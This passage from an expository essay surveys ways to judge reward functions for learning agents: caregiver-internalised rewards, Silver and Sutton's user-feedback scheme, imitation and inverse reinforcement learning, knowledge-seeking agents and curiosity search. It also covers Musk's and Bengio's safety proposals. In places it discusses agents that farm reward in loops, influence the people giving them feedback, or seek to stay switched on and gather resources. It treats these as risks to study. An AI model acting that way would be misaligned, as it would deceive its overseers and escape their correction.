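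A judge that must always be present is of limited use, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied what happens when the judge leaves. Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver disappears. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square, because moving forward now only reduces its reward.

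A second agent uses the first phase to train a separate network that predicts the caregiver's rewards. Its reward at each step is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ comes from the environment, Rₛ from the caregiver and Rᵢ from the network. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. After the caregiver left, this agent went on reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. In another version, the caregiver gave a reward whenever a second agent reached its own goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner continued to help after the caregiver left.

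The internal reward also helped with harder tasks. Some agents practised on grids with one obstacle, then moved to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did better than those with a frozen policy, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward model may carry over to new settings more easily than a policy, because it only has to assess one action at a time.

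Rᵢ is a reward, not a meta-objective. The network learns to predict past approval, and no outer loop changes it according to how agents trained on it turn out. The caregiver was also simulated and perfectly consistent, unlike parents and paid raters. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner went round in loops that earned plenty of internal reward, and it reached the square less often.

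Approval can mislead a learner even with plenty of data. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human caregiver would probably give praise as soon as the learner moved the boulder. A simple learner would then conclude that the goal was to move boulders, although the caregiver wanted it to help the other agent.

### Silver and Sutton's two levels

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, with people having the final say over the reward. Silver was central to DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go.

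Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action before anyone sees its consequences. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded signals, which come from the environment. People can provide these too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. In a footnote, they add that learning from experience doesn't rule out learning from people. A dog has only its own experience to go on, yet its dealings with people are part of that experience.

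The world contains many grounded signals, such as exam results, profits, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis, which both have defended elsewhere, that an agent could become broadly intelligent by pursuing just one such signal, because doing so in a complicated world takes many skills. But they accept that such an agent would not seem very useful to someone who wanted something else.

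Their solution is a neural network reward function that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals.

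Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals at the bottom level. In another footnote, they also describe human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing an intrinsic reward from grounded signals. This is very close to the optimal reward problem, with user feedback as the fitness function F. The footnote cites an early paper co-written by Barto and Singh, who both worked on the food-and-water grid.

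The second level exists because, as Branwen argues, the most trustworthy measure is too slow to learn from. In the week it takes a user to give one rating, a watch that reads their heart rate every minute takes 10,080 readings. But heart rate alone would be a terrible goal, since an agent rewarded for lowering it would score best if the user died. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct such errors before they do much damage. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips has its reward function changed when people show concern, well before it uses up the Earth's resources. They say that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

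The proposal is attractive, but Silver and Sutton only sketch it and report no experiment. Prejudgement can also return through the user's feedback. A user can tell within minutes whether a cake was tasty, but may not know for thirty years whether a fitness plan was good for their heart. If they rate the plan after a month, they are guessing much as the expert did with the recipe. For long-term goals, which Silver and Sutton care about most, "feedback on results" will often be a forecast.

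The sketch also doesn't explain how the network would link fitness to heart rate at the start. It could hardly learn this from ratings alone, since no user could supply feedback on the scale that Zheng's outer loop needed. The obvious shortcut is to begin with a model trained on what people write about fitness, but the method would then depend on a very large amount of human data in addition to the few ratings from users.

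It also matters whose feedback counts. A user may be delighted with an agent that raises their profits at a neighbour's expense, but the neighbour can't rate the agent. Silver and Sutton write about human concern and distress in general, but an agent would need a way to detect these in people who aren't its users. An agent that learns from feedback may also find that it can influence the person who gives it.

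### What Silver and Sutton have said since

Silver has since left DeepMind to found the London company Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders*", reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning there, co-authored Zheng's paper on learned intrinsic rewards. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

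Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes the plan in stricter terms than the 2025 paper did. Its *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* promises a system with "No pre-training. No imitation." An investor's announcement is weak evidence of what a laboratory will do. If it is accurate, the system will start with no knowledge from human text, and the reward will have to come from somewhere else. In Kahn's description of reinforcement learning, the person who trains the model sets the reward.

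In the interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says that working in simulations will help with safety because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Here too, humans would be judging behaviour, and if they change the reward function when they dislike what they see, they are running an outer loop by hand.

Sutton is blunter about imitation. In another interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he says that large language models mimic people and have no goal, so nothing in their training makes one response right and another wrong. Patel suggests that imitation could still be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agrees that this is possible in principle, but says that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. In the Sequoia podcast he says more mildly that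 prior knowledge and learning should work together.

His own research plan has an outer loop that adjusts how fast the agent learns but does not choose its reward. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent in which every component keeps learning and every weight has its own step size, which is set by meta-learning.

### Scoring a reward function by resemblance

Silver and Sutton use people's feedback as the judge. Using people's behaviour instead is worse in its plain form, where a designer scores each reward function by how closely an agent trained on it resembles a human demonstrator.

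The designer first needs records of the demonstrator's behaviour. If nobody has been recorded in a situation, no action there can resemble the demonstrator's more than another, so all actions score the same and, as in the two-action example, the outer loop has no signal to learn from. The reward function may still generalise from recorded situations, as the caregiver's rewards generalised from one obstacle to five, but the score cannot be used to check whether it has generalised correctly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by Tien and colleagues showing that reward models trained on human comparisons often pick up accidental correlations and then fail in new situations.

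For some tasks, no records of human behaviour could exist. In the Sequoia podcast, Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, which no pilot can demonstrate. He also points out that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. So even with records, the designer has to decide whether to compare movements or results, and which results.

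An agent can also score lower because it chooses better than the demonstrator. Suppose a person picks the better of two actions 70% of the time. A common measure of resemblance is the average logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the person's recorded actions. An agent that also picks the better action 70% of the time scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61, which is the highest possible score. An agent that picks at random scores −0.69. One that picks the better action 99% of the time scores −1.39, much worse than the random agent.

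If the designer instead counts how often the agent's actions match the person's, the highest-scoring agent doesn't copy occasional mistakes. Suppose the person picks the better of two actions 70% of the time. An agent that always picks the better action matches the person 70% of the time, while an agent that copies the person's proportions matches only 58% of the time. But if the person usually picks the worse action, the highest-scoring agent always picks it.

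Silver and Sutton make a similar point about ways of thinking. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by testing ideas against the world. An agent scored on how closely it resembles the people of its time would lose points for making the next such advance.

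### When the demonstrator is a machine

One way to avoid human records is to imitate another AI, which can produce as many demonstrations as anyone wants. But if that AI is a language model, it learned to write from human text, so imitating it still relies indirectly on human data. If it learned by reinforcement, it had its own reward function, which raises the same question of what should judge it.

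Javed makes a similar complaint about synthetic data. Anyone can write a program that produces a lot of harmful data, so somebody has to decide which data is good. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggests that an engineer can train on two datasets and see which reduces the error more. Javed asks in reply who would generate the data if all the engineers at the large AI companies went on holiday. Huang's test is a reasonable way to compare datasets, but engineers have to measure the error on something. If they use human text or problems with human answers, people still supply the standard.

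Javed's complaint is partly about how laboratories work today, and AI systems may come to make more of the choices. The judge would then be whatever trained those systems to choose well.

Some machines get their behaviour from neither human records nor human ratings. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who won. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals inherited the rewards their ancestors had survived with. A new agent could usefully imitate either, and Sutton expects that people will copy trained robots instead of teaching each one from scratch. But in those cases the judge was winning or surviving, and imitation would only pass on the result, including any flaws.

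### Telling goals from mistakes

The natural way to surpass human demonstrators is to match what they are trying to do instead of what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to make this possible by inferring a goal that the agent can then pursue better than the person did. But it has to separate the person's goals from their mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R, which holds the goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes every bias and weakness. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), and any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly that policy.

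Suppose a man at a canteen takes cake on 70% of days and fruit on the rest. Under the formula for human error above, if cake is worth d more to him than fruit, he takes cake with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), which equals 0.7 when βd is about 0.85. He may like cake slightly more and choose fairly carefully (d = 0.85, β = 1), or like it far more and choose carelessly (d = 8.5, β = 0.1). He may also prefer fruit but tend to take the thing he likes less, as people with bad habits sometimes do (d = −0.85, β = −1). Observing more lunches would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three give the same probability of taking cake.

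Armstrong and Mindermann showed that when several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do, does not help identify what the person wants. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, mistakes included. Another is that the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. A third is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. A realistic account, with tangled desires and a long list of particular biases, is probably more complicated than any of these, so a preference for simplicity tends to count against it.

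This result is strong, but it applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about how people go wrong. Real observers assume a great deal. For example, they mostly agree that a man who trips on the stairs did not want to fall. A designer can build in such assumptions, but they have to come from what people know or say about each other, so they are another kind of human data. Asking the man who ate the cake whether he regrets it doesn't remove the need for assumptions either, because his answer is more behaviour, and it helps only if we assume that people usually mean what they say.

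Feedback needs interpreting as well. A user who gives a fitness agent a low rating may think its advice is bad, or may be annoyed at having to get up early.

### How far a little human data can go

With reasonable assumptions, an agent can do better than the person it learned from. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng recorded an expert pilot flying the same stunts several times with a radio-controlled helicopter. No attempt was perfect, but the errors differed between attempts, so an algorithm could estimate the path the pilot was aiming for. The helicopter then flew the stunts by itself as well as the pilot did, and often better. The method assumes that errors vary. If the pilot had drifted left every time, the algorithm would have treated the drift as part of the stunt.

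Silver and Sutton mainly answer the worry about human data by arguing that a little of it can direct a great deal of autonomous learning. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

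The human proofs gave AlphaProof a starting point, but the proof checker decided what counted as success. The example shows that an agent with an excellent judge needs relatively little human data to get started. Silver and Sutton's scheme, however, requires that a small amount of human feedback itself be an excellent judge. Sutton tells Patel that mathematics is a special case because a proof is more a matter of computation, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

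The 900 comparisons behind the backflip are better evidence, because human data was the judge there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's measurements, in which each doubling of the caregiver's rewards cut the network's prediction error by about a factor of ten, are also better evidence. The 6,000 episodes lasted at most 20 steps each, so at one step a second a person could watch all of them in about 33 hours, compared with 16 years for the training of Zheng's reward function. But a backflip and a green square are easy to recognise, so nobody should expect the same numbers for a goal like "improve my life".

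Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest a rule for when a learner has had enough feedback. If B(n) is the benefit of an internal reward trained on n pieces of feedback and C(n) is the cost of providing them, the learner is ready for independence when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

which means that one more piece of feedback would cost more than it is worth. The trouble is that B depends on what the learner will face later, which neither it nor the caregiver knows. They suggest that an outer loop of cultural evolution could estimate the average over many learners. A company that is about to release a single powerful system doesn't have many earlier cases to average over.

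### Whether imitation already needs a reward

Byrnes's main objection to Silver and Sutton is that no reward of the kind they discuss would make an AI care about people. He also argues, more narrowly, that people imitate because they want to. Someone who already wants an apple sees another person take one from a cabinet, and goes to the same cabinet. A child may also take up skateboarding because the popular children at school do it. That desire is new, but it comes from admiration, which Byrnes traces to innate social instincts. If he is right, human imitation depends on rewards that exist before it.

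Sutton goes further and tells Patel that imitation is not a basic animal learning process. Babies wave their arms and move their eyes without being shown which muscles to use. Patel answers with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts the example but thinks such copying is a small addition to trial and error. But copying seems to matter a good deal for anyone who wants to build a machine that can do what human societies do.

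A more direct objection to Byrnes is that children absorb a lot from the people around them without wanting anything in particular. On this view, an infant learns that hidden objects still exist because everybody nearby behaves as if they do, and might learn to be kind in the same way. Byrnes replies that newly hatched chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist even when they have never met another animal. He adds that kindness can't be a default that children absorb without noticing, because people in every culture know that they could be unkind. The reply about chicks is convincing, but early copying could still shape what a child later finds rewarding, in which case copying and reward would influence each other.

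Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume Byrnes's view in their model. The learner counts the caregiver's approval as a reward from the first step, and without that reward it would have nothing to internalise.

A designer can still use imitation as a meta-objective in a machine. Supervised learning copies behaviour without any reward, and an outer loop can score resemblance even if the agent does not have resemblance as a goal, just as Singh's agents had no access to their fitness count. But children choose whom and what to copy, and something other than imitation has to guide that choice. This weakens the argument that machines should learn their goals by imitation because children do.

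## The case for knowledge acquisition

Children learn a lot without copying anyone, for example by dropping spoons and opening cupboards. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider et al., 2020) suggests that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life leads an animal to experiences that benefit it later. If so, a designer might do without the human demonstrator and judge a reward function by how much an agent trained on it finds out.

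*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) objects that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is not fully autonomous, because it relies on someone to define its rewards. The paper proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. This agent can score itself by comparing its beliefs before and after an observation, without human demonstrations or ratings. It often has the most to learn in situations that no human has recorded.

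Supporters also argue that knowledge helps with almost any later task. An agent that has learned its way around a hospital can deliver medicine, guide visitors or find the fire exit. This makes knowledge a natural measure for a designer who doesn't yet know what the agent will have to do.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, adds that knowledge is an objective quantity once the agent's hypotheses and their initial probabilities are fixed. Those choices matter a great deal, but there are far fewer of them than a designer faces when writing a reward function for "improve my life".

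### Four ways to measure it

The simplest measure is prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it observed. If an agent gives heads a probability of 0.75 and the coin lands tails, the squared error is 0.75², or about 0.56. An agent rewarded for prediction error goes wherever its predictions are worst.

Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error falls. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed early versions of this idea in the 1990s, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later built an agent around it. As Gershman describes it, Oudeyer's agent looks for situations where it expects its squared error to fall. Such an agent stops seeking out what it has already mastered or cannot get better at.

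An observation to which the agent gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so an outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits. The average surprise an agent expects from its next observation is the Shannon entropy of that observation.

Information gain is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. If the agent gives each hypothesis a weight w, its uncertainty is H = −Σ w log₂ w, and the gain from an observation e is

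IG(e) = H(before e) − H(after e)

Suppose an agent has a coin that is either fair or always lands heads, and it thinks these equally likely. Its uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit, and it gives heads a probability of 0.75. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, so the uncertainty drops to zero and the agent gains 1 bit. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it always does so rises to two thirds. The uncertainty is then 0.918 bits, a gain of only 0.082 bits. The expected gain from one flip is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082, or about 0.31 bits.

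Now suppose the agent knows that the coin is fair. Each outcome has probability one half, so every flip carries 1 bit of surprise. But no outcome can change what the agent believes about the coin, so the agent gains 0 bits of knowledge.

| What the agent knows about the coin | Expected squared error | Fall in error still to come | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
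| It is fair | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is fair or always lands heads | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| It always lands heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's error on the uncertain coin falls by the same amount whichever kind of coin it turns out to be. While the agent gives heads a probability of 0.75, its average squared error is 0.3125 if the coin is fair and 0.0625 if it always lands heads. Once the agent knows which coin it has, these errors fall to 0.25 and 0, a drop of 0.0625 in each case.

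Given a choice between flipping a coin it knows to be fair and one whose bias it doesn't know, an agent seeking prediction error or surprise would flip the fair coin, even though it would learn nothing from the result. This is why random noise can distract such agents. An agent seeking learning progress or information gain would flip the coin whose bias it doesn't know.

The 0.81 bits of surprise from the uncertain coin consist of 0.31 bits of information about the coin and 0.5 bits of noise. The noise is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it isn't, so it averages 0.5. In a world without randomness the noise is always zero, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking information.

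Information gain is the best of these measures in principle, but it needs an explicit list of hypotheses with a weight for each. A neural network that predicts the next camera image has no such list. Researchers therefore use substitutes, several of which Alet and colleagues describe. One is to train a group of networks on the same experience and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. If the networks were predicting flips of a fair coin, they would all settle on a probability of one half, and the reward would disappear. Another substitute is random network distillation, in which a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers and a second network is trained to reproduce them. The agent's reward is the gap between the two lists, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar.

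### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that simulates it, so simpler environments start out more probable. After each observation, it raises the weight of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It then takes the actions that maximise expected reward. A knowledge-seeking agent starts with the same weights and updates them in the same way, but chooses its actions to gain knowledge instead of reward.

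Write ν for a hypothesis about the environment, w for its weight, and ν(e) for the probability it gives to a sequence of observations e if the agent follows policy π. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w·ν(e). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, discuss two value functions, which for an agent at the start of its life come to

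entropy-seeking: V(π) = −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

information-seeking: V(π) = Σᵥ w Σₑ ν(e) log₂ (ν(e)/ξ(e))

The sums over e include every sequence of observations the agent might receive by the end of its lifetime. The entropy-seeking agent maximises expected surprise, and the information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain.

The information-seeking formula gives the same answer for the coin as before, 0.31 bits. The hypothesis that the coin is fair contributes 0.5 × (0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25)), or about 0.10 bits, and the hypothesis that it always lands heads contributes 0.5 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.21 bits.

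These agents plan ahead because the formulas cover the whole lifetime. An information-seeking agent would walk down a long, dull corridor to reach a room full of unfamiliar machines, whereas an agent that cared only about its next observation might never set off.

Aslanides built small versions that work with a limited set of hypotheses. In one demonstration, an information-seeking agent explored a ten-by-ten maze in which one square gave a reward 75% of the time. An ordinary agent would want that reward, but this one treated the square only as something to learn about. It first reached the square at step 72, with several others still to visit. By step 200 it had long since seen every square it could reach, but it was still exploring because it could improve its estimates of how likely each square was to give a reward.

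Knowledge is the agent's reward in all of this work, so the results below bear on knowledge as a meta-objective only indirectly.

### What the proofs show

A reward-seeking agent can stop exploring too early. AIXI may decide that its current behaviour is good enough and that further exploration would lose more reward than it gains, even when a much better option exists. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs an extreme case. The agent starts out believing that any departure from a certain policy will very probably lead to zero reward forever. As long as that policy yields a modest reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never discovers that the belief is false.

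Knowledge-seeking agents do better. In any computable environment without randomness, both of Orseau's variants eventually do as well, by their own measure, as the best possible policy. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extends the information-seeking variant to environments with randomness. The paper proves that this agent learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, while AIXI is only sure to learn how well its own policy does. It also proves that the agent doesn't count noise as information and that it avoids traps it can't escape, such as an empty cell, where it would have nothing more to learn.

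These proofs assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, though this is mild when the hypotheses include every computable world. Some hypotheses also make identical predictions about everything the agent has seen so far. Aslanides gives the example of emeralds that are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. An agent can rule this out on Wednesday, but there is always another version with a later date.

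The best theoretical support for the claim that knowledge helps with other tasks comes from Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent. It normally seeks reward as AIXI does, but whenever the information it could gain rises above a threshold, it seeks only information for a while. This threshold falls towards zero over time. Lattimore proved that, if the agent discounts future rewards suitably, the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI has no such guarantee, so adding periods of pure knowledge-seeking improves an agent's long-run prospects whatever the reward is.

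Aslanides points out, however, that in an uncertain world with traps, an agent can meet this standard only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. It then counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from inside the trap. A guarantee about the very long run therefore doesn't rule out disaster early on.

None of these agents can run on a computer. Leike and Hutter show that a policy within any chosen margin of the best knowledge-seeking policy is "limit computable", meaning that a program could produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had done so. For the best policy itself they have only a weaker result, and they expect that no ordinary program could approach it even in that sense. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe these agents as models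 of rational behaviour that were never meant to be efficient.

Small details of the measure can also change which action the agent chooses. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that has two possible actions and doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. One action would reveal which, but there is a 90% chance that the world will end first and the agent will observe nothing. The other action reveals nothing and has a 50% chance of ending the world. Because the probabilities of the observations add up to less than 1, the entropy-seeking formula gives 0.43 to the informative action and 0.5 to the useless one, so the agent takes the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects this, giving 1 bit to the informative action and 0 to the other.

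### Knowledge as the judge

If knowledge were the meta-objective, the fitness F(h) in the optimal reward problem would be the amount of information an agent's history h contains about the environment. The best reward function by this standard does not have to reward information. An agent that plans two steps ahead cannot account for what it would learn in a room ten steps away, but a simple reward for leaving familiar places might get it there.

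A meta-objective can also take more computation than a reward, because the outer loop needs only one score per lifetime, while the agent needs a reward at every step. For instance, a designer could train a separate program on the agent's whole history and then test how well that program predicts what happens in parts of the environment it has not seen.

Such a test would avoid a weakness of information gain, which measures how much more certain the agent has become, whether or not it is right. Suppose a coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four. The agent is 75% confident that the coin is the first kind, but it is the second. When the coin lands tails, the agent's confidence correctly drops to 50%. Its uncertainty rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, so it scores −0.19 even though its belief has become more accurate. An agent's own expected gain is never negative, but a judge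 has to score what actually happened. In a simulator, the designer knows the answer and can check how much probability the agent assigns to it. Outside a simulator, the answer is unknown, so the judge has to rely on the agent's predictions of new observations.

The experiment by Alet and colleagues comes fairly close to judging a learned reward function by the knowledge its agent acquires. They searched for short programs that compute a curiosity reward from what the agent observes. Their formal objective was the total task reward over an agent's lifetime, but they introduced task reward only after their main search. In that search, the agents moved around an image-based grid world, and each program's score was the number of different cells its agent visited.

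They allowed each program up to seven operations, such as training a small network or measuring the distance between two predictions. Removing duplicates and obvious failures left about 52,000 programs. They tested half of these, starting with those that resembled earlier successes and cutting off runs that fell well behind the leaders. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on a single graphics processor. Most programs did poorly, and only about 0.5% stood out.

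The best program has five operations, and Alet and colleagues knew of nobody who had proposed it before. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the agent's current situation. The network also predicts that action from the previous situation, and the reward is the difference between the two predictions. Since the network in effect learns the agent's habits, the agent gets the most reward by moving between places where it tends to act differently. The search scored programs by how many cells agents visited, and this one led agents to visit many, although it doesn't refer to cells, novelty or knowledge. Thirteen of the best sixteen programs were variants of the same idea.

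Alet and colleagues then tested the 2,000 best programs on two tasks that had their own rewards, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a two-part pendulum. These tasks had lifetimes 15 to 20 times as long and gave the agent a list of numbers instead of an image. Over 90% of the programs whose agents had visited more than 400 grid cells also did well on each new task.

They also tested the top sixteen programs on two simulated walking robots. On the four-legged robot, the average reward with these programs was 67.5 to 80.0, compared with 67.4 to 98.8 for published curiosity methods and −95.3 to −39.9 for constant or random bonuses. (The ranges are one standard deviation around the mean.) On the one-legged hopper, the programs again did about as well as the published methods and better than the constant or random bonuses.

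This is good evidence that a judge with no information about a task can select rewards that help with it. It is weaker evidence for knowledge in particular, because counting visited cells is a crude stand-in. An agent that passed through every cell and learned nothing would get full marks. The later tests also combined curiosity with the task reward. A second search, using the spacecraft task, had found the formula

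r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T)·i + (t/T)·r] / (1 + i)

where i is the curiosity reward, r is the task reward, and t/T is the fraction of the agent's life that has passed. At the start of life this equals i. By the end, if i is small, it is close to r. The agent explores when it is young and works when it is old.

Some change of this kind seems unavoidable, because a judge that counts only knowledge scores an agent no higher for using it. Suppose a goal is hidden in one of 64 equally likely squares. Finding it earns 6 bits, but going back to it a hundred times earns nothing more. The learned reward in Zheng's *Empty Rooms* did encourage agents to go back, because the judge there was a task score.

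Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful a fact is. Learning which of two berries is poisonous is worth 1 bit, while learning the position of every pebble on a beach is worth millions. A judge that scored only information would favor agents that studied the pebbles. So "knowledge helps with almost any task" is true of some knowledge but not most. A designer could limit the score to the questions that matter, but would then be deciding what matters, much as Orseau's teacher does.

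### An agent that chooses its own goals

Like Orseau, Gershman wants the agent to do without a teacher, but his subjective functions measure its success differently. He points out that methods with an outer loop usually tie it to task performance. This prevents the learned objective from becoming trivial, for example by giving every outcome the maximum reward, but the standard is still external. He wants a standard that depends on the agent itself but is still hard to cheat. It should also lead the agent to a wide range of goals, favour goals within its reach, reuse calculations that the agent already makes, and not depend much on how the designer describes the world.

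His candidate, expected prediction error, meets the demand for reuse because reinforcement-learning agents already calculate errors in their predictions of reward. At each step the error is

δ = r + γV̂(next situation) − V̂(current situation)

where V̂ is the agent's estimate of future reward. When these errors are added up over time, with later ones discounted by γ, each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and what remains is the V − V̂ from earlier, the reward the agent would really get minus its current estimate.

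Suppose a goal is three steps away, γ is 0.9, and reaching the goal ends the attempt. An agent that goes straight there gets a discounted reward of 0.9³, or 0.729. If the agent's current estimate of that reward is 0.2, the goal scores 0.729 − 0.2, or 0.529. Once the agent has learned the route, its estimate is 0.729 and the score is zero. A goal that it cannot reach, and does not expect to reach, also scores zero. The agent therefore picks goals that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current ability.

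Gershman connects this to an experiment by Chu and Schulz with children aged four and five. Some pencils on a wall were within easy reach, and the children had to jump for others. Most children took an easy pencil when asked to fetch one, but they tended to go for the high ones when invited to play a game to get one. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable results, which tell them more about their own abilities.

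Such an agent learns how to get things, and it learns about the rest of the world only along the way. Learning progress and information gain treat good and bad news alike. Gershman sees this as a drawback, since an agent that pursues unpleasant surprises may spend a lot of time in unpleasant places. This worry is reasonable for an agent that has to live in those places, but not for a judge of knowledge. Gershman also says his framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and he reports no test of it on an artificial agent.

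### Curiosity as a safety measure

Some people also defend this aim on safety grounds. The best-known argument is Elon Musk's. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build an AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe, and that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". He compared this with the way people treat chimpanzees, saying that we could hunt them all down but are instead glad that they exist and try to protect their habitats. When he launched his AI company xAI that July, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without.

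He still held this view in February 2026. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes next, and that Mars, which is mostly rocks, is dull by comparison.

In the terms used above, Musk claims that people are a large and lasting source of expected information gain, so an AI that destroyed them would give up much of the information it could gain. The nearest formal support is the proof that information-seeking agents avoid traps, but a trap in that proof is a place where learning stops, and a universe without people would still contain much to learn. The argument therefore depends on the AI gaining more information from people than it could by using their land and energy for something else. Musk does not say in these interviews how he would measure curiosity or train an AI to have it. Critics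 add that an AI could be fascinated by people and still treat them badly, as a scientist can with mice.

Yoshua Bengio also wants an AI that seeks understanding, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part produces theories to account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to track their uncertainty, so that the system gives a probability instead of committing to one theory too soon.

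They hope that the Scientist AI could help human scientists and also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before such a system took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and would block it if that probability was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that its work had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. That is encouraging, but a working Scientist AI as capable as the strongest current systems would be far better evidence than the inventor's own assessment.

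The two proposals differ most over whether the AI should have goals. Musk's AI has one, and people are safe as long as keeping them around serves it. Bengio and his colleagues worry about any capable AI that pursues goals in the world, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost all of them. An information-seeking agent seems a clear example, since it could learn more with bigger telescopes, faster computers and a longer life. The makers of a Scientist AI use understanding as the standard for training it, but the system is not supposed to care whether it learns anything further.

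Neither proposal uses knowledge to choose between reward functions. Musk's is closest to Orseau's agent, whose goal is knowledge. Bengio's has no policy to reward, so it has no reward function to judge.

Because a Scientist AI does not act, however, it cannot gather evidence itself. If it sees the uncertain coin land heads, it reports a probability of two thirds that the coin always does so, then does nothing more until it is asked another question. Orseau's agent would flip the coin again. People can still ask a Scientist AI which experiment would tell them the most, and then decide whether to run it. But they will sometimes be slow to decide, and a laboratory in a hurry could connect the answers directly to its equipment, which would turn the system into a knowledge-seeking agent.

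## The case for homeostasis and a stable environment

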